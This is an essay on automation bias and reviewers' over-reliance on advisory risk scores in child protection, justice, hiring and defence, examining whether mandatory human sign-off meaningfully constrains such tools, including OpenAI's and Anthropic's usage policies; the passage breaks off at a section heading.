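# Automation bias and over-reliance on advisory risk scores in safety and compliance decisions

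## What an advisory risk score is and what over-reliance on it means

An advisory risk score is a number, colour or category that software computes about a person or case and gives to a reviewer, the person who formally makes the decision. Judges see such scores when they rule on bail, and child protection workers see them when they choose which families to investigate. Recruiters, insurers, police analysts and border officers also receive them. Many laws, contracts and internal policies contain a "no fully autonomous decisions" commitment, which requires a person to make or approve any consequential decision. Data protection law similarly distinguishes solely automated decisions from those with meaningful human involvement, in which someone with authority and competence actually considers the case and can change the result.

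The value of such a commitment depends on how the reviewer uses the score. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, a person has approved every decision, but the outcomes are the same as if the software had decided alone.

### One call, from data to decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a predictive model to score reports of child neglect and abuse. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county first used the model in August 2016, and it "supports" call screeners and their supervisors.

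Suppose a teacher phones the county about a nine-year-old who keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener takes down the report, and software looks up the family's records. The version that the Associated Press (2017) described used more than 100 variables, including earlier contact with child welfare and the criminal justice system. It combined them into one score from 1 to 20, with 20 as the highest risk. The score predicted only whether someone would report the child again or the authorities would remove the child from the home. It did not measure whether a report like the teacher's was true.

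A threshold is the point on the scale at which a score triggers an action. Allegheny County (2024) describes the rules in force at the time. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the application preselects "screen in", which means an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are seven or older, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the application preselects "screen out". Otherwise the screener sees the number. The boy's family, with a score of 19, gets the high-risk label.

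The screener and her supervisor can now leave the preselected answer alone or change it. A decision that departs from the score's recommendation is an override, and the county reports that intake supervisors override regularly. They may have good reason to. In a survey for the tool's process evaluation, Allegheny County (2019) found that only half of the screeners were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Those who doubted it worried that it ignored a family's circumstances, such as services that were already improving things at home. Say the boy's mother started treatment two months ago and a caseworker now visits every week. The screener could learn this from the file or with one phone call. Over-reliance concerns whether she checks and how she uses what she learns.

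### Four jobs a score can do

The same number has quite different effects depending on where it enters the procedure.

Some risk scores set the order in which people review cases. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes a common government version, a triage or streaming system that determines what type or quality of human judgement a case receives. A person still decides every case, but a family at the bottom of the list may wait for weeks, and the reviewer has no recommendation to override.

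Some software uses the score to filter cases out, dropping every case on one side of a threshold without anyone reviewing it. For example, an employer's system may reject applicants below a cut-off before a recruiter sees them. Somebody chose the cut-off, and the recruiter decides about everyone who passes it, but no person decides about the applicants who fall below it.

Some advisory systems recommend an outcome but leave the decision to a person. For example, a lending system labels an applicant "high risk" and the loan officer enters the decision herself. Agreeing and disagreeing take about the same number of keystrokes, though disagreeing may take more courage.

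An advisory score can set a default, so that its recommendation takes effect unless somebody argues against it. Allegheny County's two protocols work this way. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) stresses that an automatic screen-in is only the default action and does not oblige anyone to screen in. Screeners are free to depart from the score, but they have to make a case for doing so, while a tired screener who does nothing has followed it.

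A single tool can do more than one of these jobs, and a vendor could say of any of them that a person makes the final decision. Only a recommendation or a default gives the reviewer something to agree or disagree with, so most of the research on deference concerns those two. A filter can cause as much harm without leaving any record that a person agreed with it.

### What makes a score wrong

Even a good model will give a score of 19 to many families in which nothing bad follows, so the score by itself is neither right nor wrong. Errors appear only when a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A false positive is a case that the system flags although the feared outcome would not have happened, and a false negative is a case that it does not flag although the outcome does happen. Lowering the threshold catches more children in danger but also sends investigators to more families who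 did not need them, and raising it does the reverse.

When an outcome is rare, the trade-off between misses and false alarms is harsher than people tend to expect. Take 10,000 reports, of which 200 concern a child who will come to serious harm, and a tool that flags 90% of those children and 10% of all the others. It flags 180 children in danger and 980 who are not. The tool classifies 90% of cases correctly, but 84% of its flags are false positives. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley argued in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that designers often ignore the base rate (how common the condition is) when they set the balance between false alarms and misses, and that people then stop heeding the alarm. A screener who has learned from experience that most flags are false is right, but she will also be slower to act on the 180 that are correct.

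Nobody sees all the errors. If the county investigates, helps the family and no harm occurs, a correct flag looks like a false positive. If the county screens out a call, a false negative may go unnoticed for years.

A decision can also go wrong when the score is accurate. Kazim and Tomlinson describe several ways officials can make bad decisions. A faulty system may leave out a relevant factor or count an irrelevant one, and an official who relies on its score repeats the mistake. But an official may also treat a sound score as the only relevant information, or use it for a decision it wasn't designed to inform. Treating the boy's score of 19 as proof that the teacher's report is true would be a mistake of that last kind.

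### Where the vocabulary comes from

The ideas come from aviation. Kazim and Tomlinson trace them to a 1985 article by Earl Wiener about cockpit crews, and credit Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with the 1996 definition that most researchers still use. Under that definition, people show automation bias when they use a machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement" (a mental shortcut) for actively looking for information and thinking it through. For example, a pilot might stop scanning the gauges because she assumes the computer would warn her of a problem.

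The two standard types of error also come from Mosier and Skitka's work. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on four years of this research, describes an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it against other information, or even despite contrary indications. Participants in her group's simulated flight tasks made both kinds of error, although they knew the aid was fallible. *Automation Bias* (1998), a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, included the errors in the definition, so "automation bias" came to mean both a habit and the errors that result from it.

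*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely, but it is more useful to separate the two terms. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. Over-reliance is following a score when it is wrong and the reviewer could have known it. A screener who follows the score without ever opening a file shows automation bias on every call, but she over-relies on the score only when it is wrong and the file would have shown the error.

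Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, "disuse" for neglect of automation that would have helped, and "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without regard for how people will then perform. A better-known term related to disuse is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the person. Kazim and Tomlinson also discuss selective adherence, where a decision-maker follows advice that fits what she already believes and ignores advice that does not. A single reviewer might show over-reliance, aversion and selective adherence in the same week, which is a reason to distrust general claims that people do or do not defer to machines.

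Researchers disagree about why people stop checking. Skitka and her co-authors argued that people save mental effort where they can, whatever they think of the computer. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasised attention. In Kazim and Tomlinson's summary of it, automation bias arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, with omission errors associated with systems that alert and commission errors with systems that recommend. The 2010 review also attributed automation bias as a whole to "overtrust", more trust than the system's performance warrants. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats effort and overtrust as rival explanations, but findings it reports suggest that each matters more under different conditions. Participants' belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed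 bad advice when all the relevant data were plainly visible, but vigilance and effort mattered much more when the data took work to find.

Pairing alerts with omission errors and recommendations with commission errors suits a cockpit better than a call centre. Suppose the boy's score had wrongly been 8, and all the children in his home were over seven. Under Allegheny's rules, the screener would have seen "low-risk protocol" with "screen out" preselected. Leaving that selection in place would be a commission error, because she would be acting on a wrong cue. If the system showed nothing for low scores, the same failure to visit the boy would be an omission error. Counts of the two types therefore depend partly on the design of the display.

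### Weak and strong automation bias

The difficult part of the definition of over-reliance is "could have known". Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, argue that contrary evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the expertise proper to the role could, with optimal effort, recognise that it contradicts the cue. Its presence somewhere in the system is not enough. If workload or bad design makes checking unreasonably hard, they do not count the mistake as automation bias. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some of the names. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias.

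This seems like a fair way to assign blame, but an analyst who has no time to check will approve the same wrong names as one who can't be bothered to. A finding of "no automation bias" therefore doesn't guarantee that a person is deciding anything.

The paper divides the cases that pass the test into weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the cue, or its absence, without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, she has considered that evidence and follows the cue anyway. The screener shows the weak kind if she never opens the boy's file. She shows the strong kind if she reads about the treatment and the weekly visits, judges that the family needs no investigation, and still leaves "screen in" in place because she assumes there must be a reason for the computer's recommendation. The paper describes weak bias as negligence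 and strong bias as epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. According to the paper, this deference compromises both the reviewer's autonomy and her duty to exercise judgement.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate in view. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert adopted AI advice that contradicted their own earlier assessment. Switching improved accuracy in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct assessment in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%. Because this rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, it understates how often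 the experts followed the advice when it was wrong. Overall, accuracy still improved with the AI's help.

An anonymous reviewer of the Delft paper objected that such reversals may be rational, since an expert who is unsure of her own estimate and has had good experience with the system should give its output more weight. Excluding such experts leaves only people who follow the cue despite being confident that it is wrong, and there may be none. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's real performance, regardless of the user's self-confidence. Their answer is not fully convincing on the pathology data. Chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29, so it hardly shows that the experts would have done better to ignore the AI whenever they disagreed with it.

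The paper's second answer is better. A loan officer might think a small-business applicant is probably creditworthy, without being confident. The applicant's income is irregular but legitimate. The scoring system labels him high risk, and the officer knows that its training data underrepresent gig-economy workers. She defers anyway because the system is usually right. Her low confidence does not excuse her, since she had a specific reason to distrust this score. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner in a game. Among those who had independently judged that the partner would very likely not cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% after advice labelled as AI-generated. The same advice had no significant effect when labelled as an expert's. So people do set aside their own assessment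 for a machine's, but it is much less clear how often they do so when they have as good a reason to distrust it as the loan officer had.

The distinction matters for remedies because making a reviewer open the file can help only against the weak kind. It is also harder to draw in practice. The Delft paper repeats a caution from Parasuraman and Manzey, who found little evidence on whether people who make these errors weigh the contrary information and discount it or look at it without taking it in.

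Some people defer to a score without overestimating its reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because a score reduced the personal and professional risk of the decision.

### Why the agreement rate cannot settle it

The easiest figure for agencies to produce is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the score's recommendation. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases, the score is wrong in 50, and she agrees with it 97% of the time, so she overrides it in 30. Assume also that each case has only two possible outcomes, so an override is correct exactly when the score is wrong.

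| Where the overrides fall | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 on wrong scores | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 at random | about 1.5 | about 28.5 | about 77 |
| All 30 on right scores | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| No overrides at all | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Her agreement rate is 97% wherever the 30 overrides land, but her catch rate, the share of wrong scores that she corrects, can vary. If all 30 land on wrong scores, her catch rate is 60%. If they land at random, about 5% of them hit a wrong score, because 5% of all scores are wrong. She then fixes 1.5 errors on average and creates 28.5 new ones. That leaves 48.5 + 28.5 = 77 errors, compared with 50 if she had signed everything unread.

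If *c* of her 30 overrides correct a wrong score, the errors left are 50 − *c* + (30 − *c*), or 80 − 2*c*. She makes fewer errors than the score alone only if *c* exceeds 15, meaning that more than half of her overrides are right. This rule treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. An agency that considers one missed child as bad as ten needless investigations would accept many overrides that led to needless investigations for the sake of a few that caught a child the score had missed.

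If we know how many scores were wrong, we can use the agreement rate to work out the minimum number of wrong scores the reviewer accepted. If 50 scores were wrong and she overrode 30, she caught at most 60% of the errors and accepted at least 20. Even then, she may not have over-relied on the scores, because the files may have contained nothing that would have revealed those 20 errors.

A low agreement rate is just as ambiguous. Between December 2016 and November 2018, Allegheny County staff agreed with the tool on 61% of the referrals it had marked for automatic screen-in. They overrode nearly four in ten of those flags, so they did not simply accept every one. But the agreement rate does not show how many of the overridden flags were wrong, so it cannot show whether staff spared families needless investigations or left children in danger.

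## The view that a required human decision limits what a score can do

Defenders of a commitment to require a human decision argue that a person has advantages a score lacks, so the requirement limits what the software can do to anyone. This argument is strong if the person uses those advantages, but most of the published commitments require little more than that a person be present.

### What a person can add

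A model can use only the data it was given. The call screener in Pittsburgh has the teacher on the line, and she can phone the caseworker who visits the boy's family. Take the invented tool from the previous section, which flags 1,160 reports, 180 of them about children who will come to serious harm. Suppose phone calls turn up good support at home for 20% of those 180 families and for 60% of the other 980. The supported group then contains 36 children who will come to serious harm and 588 who will not, so its risk is about 6%. The risk among the remaining flagged families is 27%. The tool had put both groups in one category with a risk of 16%. To separate them, the screener doesn't have to predict harm better than the model, but she needs a relevant fact that the model lacked and the time to find it.

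The argument is much weaker when the screener has no information beyond what the system has. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, an operator in that position and under extreme time pressure can't reliably serve as the main safeguard by overriding individual decisions. The article recommends controlling the system's design and having operators watch for signs of general breakdown. Call screening differs from combat, but a screener who sees only the score and the records behind it has a similar problem.

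Even after the phone call, someone has to decide whether a 6% risk warrants an investigation. Screening out the supported group would spare 588 families an investigation and leave 36 endangered children without one, or about 16 families per child. An agency that considers a missed child ten times as bad as a needless investigation would screen the group out, but one that considers it 20 times as bad would not. Data on past cases cannot determine how much worse a missed child is. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, makes a similar argument about federal rule-making, which it describes as a series of value choices requiring judgement calls that algorithms cannot make. The post adds that putting someone "in the loop" is not enough for these decisions, because it demotes people who ought to be in charge.

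A county could reply that it settled the ratio when it chose the threshold, and that using one ratio for everybody is fairer than letting each screener use their own. This is a good reply for ordinary cases, but it is weaker when a family's situation includes something nobody considered when setting the threshold, such as a mother who might abandon her treatment if investigators turned up.

Defenders also want someone who can give reasons and answer for the decision. Another post on Notice & Comment, about AI tools for evaluating federal contract bids, points out that the US Administrative Procedure Act presupposes a human decision-maker who deliberates and can explain the decision on the record. In its 1983 *State Farm* ruling, the Supreme Court required agencies to show a reasoned analysis of the facts. The Act binds federal agencies, not county call centres, but the same reasoning applies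 to a screener. Her supervisor can ask why she sent investigators, and can discipline her if the answer is bad. The weakness in this argument is that she can approve a score only because it was on the screen and still write a good explanation afterwards.

Finally, the affected person has someone to argue with. The boy's mother can show an official her treatment records, and the official can change the result. She may get this chance late, though, because a family usually learns about a hotline report only when an investigator arrives, after the score has already been used in deciding whether to investigate.

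A reviewer who takes responsibility for a decision and hears objections to it has some value, even if they hardly ever override the score. A defender of the view could rely on that value and drop the claim that reviewers correct many errors. But the reviewer would then answer for decisions that the software effectively made, and the person affected would be arguing with someone who will not change anything. The required human decision would be a courtesy and would no longer limit what the score can do.

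### Who makes the promise

US legislators have proposed human-in-the-loop rules sector by sector, including in healthcare, education and criminal justice. The overview of these bills by Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council, finds that their wording varies widely. Some bills prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, a rule a business could satisfy by considering one other factor. Others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, which a signature at the end might satisfy. Still others require businesses to preserve in-person assistance, which a business could do without changing how it makes decisions. The overview also discusses whether the human takes part from the start or only on appeal. European data protection law and the EU's AI Act contain their own versions of these rules.

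AI companies promise human review in their contracts and in the rules for their customers. In a June 2026 reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as national security "without appropriate human review". Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, has acknowledged that a rule is not enough and called for a "workforce transformation" so that humans make the final calls, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

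Public agencies usually promise less. Allegheny County says that its model supports call screeners and that they may change its default of automatic screen-in. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports of child abuse and neglect, has used predictive scores since 2018. A critical Defector article reports that the agency argues its algorithms need no public oversight because they "simply prioritize cases" for employees to review and make no final decisions. The original model uses 279 variables to score families' risk, and the agency now has six algorithms.

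Allegheny's statement concerns a recommendation that a screener can accept or reject case by case, while New York's concerns the order in which cases are reviewed. ACS receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and has roughly 50,000 cases open at any time, so its staff cannot give every family the same attention. If a score determines which files get a closer look, it affects families before any official has decided anything about them. Even if an employee makes every final decision, that is a poor reason to exempt the ranking from oversight. Outsiders can't easily check how much the ranking matters, because the yearly disclosures that city law requires do not explain exactly how caseworkers use the algorithms.

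### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which rules out using the company's technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", with "social credit" systems as an example. On its face, this red line covers any high-stakes decision that software makes by itself.

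The contract language that OpenAI quotes in the same post is narrower than the red line. It lets the Department use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not "assume" any other high-stakes decision for which "the same authorities" require "approval by a human decisionmaker". Those authorities are law, regulation and Department policy, which the first half of the sentence names when it covers autonomous weapons. The clause therefore applies only where an existing rule requires a person's approval. If no rule does, the Department could automate a high-stakes decision without breaching this sentence, although it would cross the red line.

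Suppose the Department used a model to rank its employees for security re-investigation, and its policy required an official to approve every revoked clearance. The model could not revoke a clearance, but its ranking could still determine whose files the official opens, unless another rule required human approval of that choice. The model could also recommend revocation in each case, and the official could approve every recommendation. Even then, the model would not have "assumed" anything, because a person gave each approval.

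How much the clause forbids therefore depends on how many existing rules require human approval, and the quoted language identifies none for decisions outside weapons. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* notes that even the weapons directive it cites doesn't make human approval mandatory. The directive calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgement over the use of force, without defining "appropriate".

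Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on technical and staffing controls. It supplies the models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around them and has cleared staff working with the government. Glover (2026) reports in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that such technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. This is plausible for a request that a model can refuse, but less so for over-reliance. Monitoring software can inspect the analyst's question and the model's answer, but neither shows whether she opened the file before approving. In its post, OpenAI also explains at some length why its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons will hold, and claims that these rules are protected against later changes in law. It offers no comparable explanation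 for automated decisions and claims no such protection for the rules on them.

The full contract is not public, so it may contain a broader clause. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that OpenAI had not identified the type of contract and that any analysis without the full text is incomplete. In September, The Intercept (2026) published heavily redacted documents it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI responded that one of them appeared to be an earlier draft containing language it had rejected. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft.

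OpenAI has since described the restriction more broadly. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, lists "no use of OpenAI technology for high-stakes automated decisions" among the contractual restrictions, without the qualification about existing authorities. Either the unpublished text is more restrictive than the excerpt, or the July post is a loose summary of it.

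The *Principles for National Security Partnerships* that OpenAI released with that post make a stronger commitment, and the company applies them to its existing work with the Department. They rule out any system that would "make or automatically trigger" a decision directly affecting a particular person's legal status, safety, liberty or rights, whether or not another law requires approval. For example, a model may not determine that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. The principles also require human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and they acknowledge that reviewers may defer to the system or lack the capacity to assess its output. OpenAI's response is to help governments understand those risks and to design tools that make intervention practical, but it sets no minimum review time or required rate of error correction. The principles are company policy,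 which OpenAI expects to revise with experience, and they do not appear in the published contract excerpts.

### The companies' rules for customers

Ordinary customers must follow general usage policies, which both OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A copy from November 2025 had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new text covers decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas that include employment, credit, insurance and migration.

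The change matters for filters, because an employer who automatically rejects every applicant below a cut-off has taken a step that affects those applicants without human review. But the policy does not define human review or require the reviewer to have any particular training, see anything besides the score, or have the power to change the result. OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions. The company bans a few uses even with human review, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling".

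Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more demanding. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the company announced the new version on 8 October, to take effect on 12 November. A qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to implement a decision. To qualify, the reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI produced the recommendation, which gives that person a reason to ask for an explanation. An August 2025 update had limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see, but the new ones apply to any customer who uses the models for such recommendations.

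The policy also treats some rankings as recommendations. Ranking job candidates or tenants requires review, as does setting priority on a medical waiting list. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rule by saying that the software only sorts applications. In law enforcement and criminal justice, Anthropic goes further and prohibits customers from using its models to make or even "suggest" decisions, including decisions to investigate, detain or release. This restricts the score itself, so a judge could not use such a recommendation on bail however carefully she reviewed it. However, Anthropic may negotiate different restrictions with some government customers.

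The review requirements exempt some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. They also exclude internal analysis that is not the final recommendation, and cases where the model applies a fixed formula without judging the individual. Neither company's policy covers a score that a county computes with its own statistical model, as many agencies do.

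### How a score can decide within the rules

An organisation could keep its promise of a human decision and still let the score determine outcomes. It could have staff open only the highest-scoring files, or have a reviewer approve every recommendation she receives.

| Commitment | Staff open only the top-ranked files | Reviewer approves every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted Department of War clause | Allowed, unless an existing rule requires human approval of that step | Allowed, since a person approves |
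| OpenAI's usage policies | Arguable, since leaving a file unopened may or may not be a "step" | Allowed if looking at the recommendation counts as review |
| OpenAI's national security principles | Arguable, if the ranking triggers no decision automatically | Contrary to the aim, but with no test for detecting it |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Review required in listed areas such as hiring, with no stated depth | A breach only if the review was not "meaningful", which the policy does not define |
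| New York's "prioritize" statement | Allowed, and close to what the agency describes | Allowed |

Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants and a recruiter with time to read 50 applications. If a model ranks the applicants and she interviews the best ten of the top 50, she has made every hiring decision herself. She never reached the other 1,950, though nobody formally rejected them. Anthropic's policy requires somebody qualified to review the ranking, but she might look down the list, move a few names and consider the review done. She would have to read at least some applications from the bottom to review it properly.

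A reviewer who approves everything is harder to assess from outside, because she may have read every file and found that the software was right, or she may have read none. The word "meaningfully" should distinguish these cases, but to enforce it, a company would need evidence from the customer's office of what she opened and changed.

### What the view has to show

A required human decision limits what a score can do only if reviewers correct a substantial share of wrong scores without overturning right ones at a similar rate.

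Any count of the errors that human reviewers catch has to include errors in cases they never opened. A hypothetical child-protection tool makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 reports, of which 980 are false alarms and 20 are endangered children it fails to flag. If screeners examined only the flagged reports and judged every one perfectly, they would correct 98% of the errors and still miss all 20 children. Defenders of this view therefore need to measure separately how often reviewers with ordinary caseloads catch false alarms and how often they catch missed cases.

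## The view that human sign-off is often a formality

Critics of mandatory human sign-off doubt that reviewers correct many wrong scores, and some think the requirement itself does harm. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people can't reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore help governments adopt tools they ought to reject. He has much more evidence about how reviewers perform than about how the policies affect governments' choices.

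### What 41 policies expect of a reviewer

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned US criminal justice risk scores or Allegheny County's screening tool, which he chose because they were controversial. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular score, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a bail recommendation. He sorted the documents by which of three principles each one emphasised, and he objects to all three.

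| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | On the letter of the law, any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often use their discretion badly |
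| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the word precisely, and the usual ingredients rarely help |

Laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions have the least effect in the areas that most worry the public, such as courts and child protection. A person normally makes the final decision there, so the restriction doesn't apply. Many of these laws also let people request human review, but people have to know about that right, and they can use it only after the decision has harmed them.

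Green cites research on discretion in which people struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. He also reports that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the real rate, and that US judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants. The judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

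In these examples, the police officers' approval was close to a formality, but the judges changed many outcomes, for the worse in Green's view. His evidence therefore supports the claim that people oversee algorithms poorly more strongly than the claim that they rubber-stamp them. He also acknowledges an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many erroneous scores.

The documents that require "meaningful" input suggest that a reviewer should have the authority to disagree, understand how the tool works and consider all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority. As for understanding, Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, so even trained reviewers may not consider all the relevant information.

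An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this underlying problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Green thinks judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

The argument is weaker when the reviewer can learn something the software didn't know, as the Pittsburgh screener does when she phones the caseworker. Green replies that people who see a risk score give risk more weight relative to everything else, often without noticing. That would make the phone call less useful, but it would probably still help.

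### How oversight can protect a bad tool

Green's second claim is that a promise of human review makes people less critical of the tool. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, and relied on judges' discretion to address these concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

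Green finds this contradictory. He argues that judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change any sentence, and that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This slightly overstates the conflict, because a court can consistently allow a piece of evidence to tip some cases while forbidding judges to rely on it alone. But he is right that the court passed its doubts about the tool on to trial judges in a list of warnings, without telling them how much weight a doubtful score deserves. Green thinks the court should have examined the tool itself, and that an agency that expects staff to override a score very often should improve the score or stop using it.

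Officials can also promote an algorithm as reliable and then cite human review to deflect criticism. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that a person must review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. All three companies behind the technology also blamed its users. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

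Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system she barely controls fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error.

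Elish doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes, or that blame always falls on them. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault apart from patients' reports of pain, and months of inquiries had passed before the press took up the story. A caseworker with a wrong score on her screen and the full file one click away is probably easier to blame, even if she had two minutes for the case, because she looks much more like someone who should have known. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) extends the point to law, arguing that failures of human review are often outside the reviewer's control and that UK and EU law should avoid making the reviewer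 a scapegoat.

Fear of blame may also affect her decision. If a child dies after she overrides a score, she alone made that decision, whereas if she followed the score, she can at least point to the tool. The surveyed Canadian judges and lawyers were attracted to risk scores for this reason. Making reviewers more accountable could therefore make them defer to the scores more, unless their managers are also held accountable for the tool.

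### Quasi-automated decisions and confused roles

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the result. In one of his examples, software combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media, to estimate how likely a passenger is to be a criminal, and border officers decide whom to search. In theory they may ignore the software's leads, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because the police also use searches to test the software, so even a fruitless search is useful to them.

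Wagner's evidence for this is thin. It consists largely of conversations with people who know the systems and a figure from the EU's border agency that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The figure is for ordinary checks, but he reasonably doubts that officers get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion.

He proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. The reviewer may lack the time, qualifications, support or information she needs, or have to adapt to a system that should have been built around her. She may also carry heavy liability if something goes wrong, or rarely disagree with the machine. An inspector could check most of these without knowing which scores were wrong. Rare disagreement is a weaker sign because the scores may simply be good, and a manager who treated it as proof might push staff into overriding good scores.

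Wagner's most important point is that people may lose legal protections when a company adds a nominal reviewer. Some protections, such as the GDPR's rights to an explanation, apply only to automated decisions, and the company may be able to argue that its decision no longer qualifies. European regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but somebody still has to prove that the review was a token one. Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automated decisions.

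The reviewer's purpose is also often unclear. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to do what an algorithm does badly, without considering the new problems that the combination creates. The paper distinguishes nine roles a reviewer might have, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down.

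These roles can conflict. A screener whose job is to correct errors should pass quickly over the clear cases and spend an hour on the doubtful ones. If her job is to show every family respect, she should give each of them some time. If her job is to answer for the outcome, she may prefer whichever decision is easiest to defend. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the role and to regulate the whole system of people and software, but they take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. Most of Green's evidence concerns correction, so it doesn't show that reviewers fail in the other roles.

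### Green's alternative

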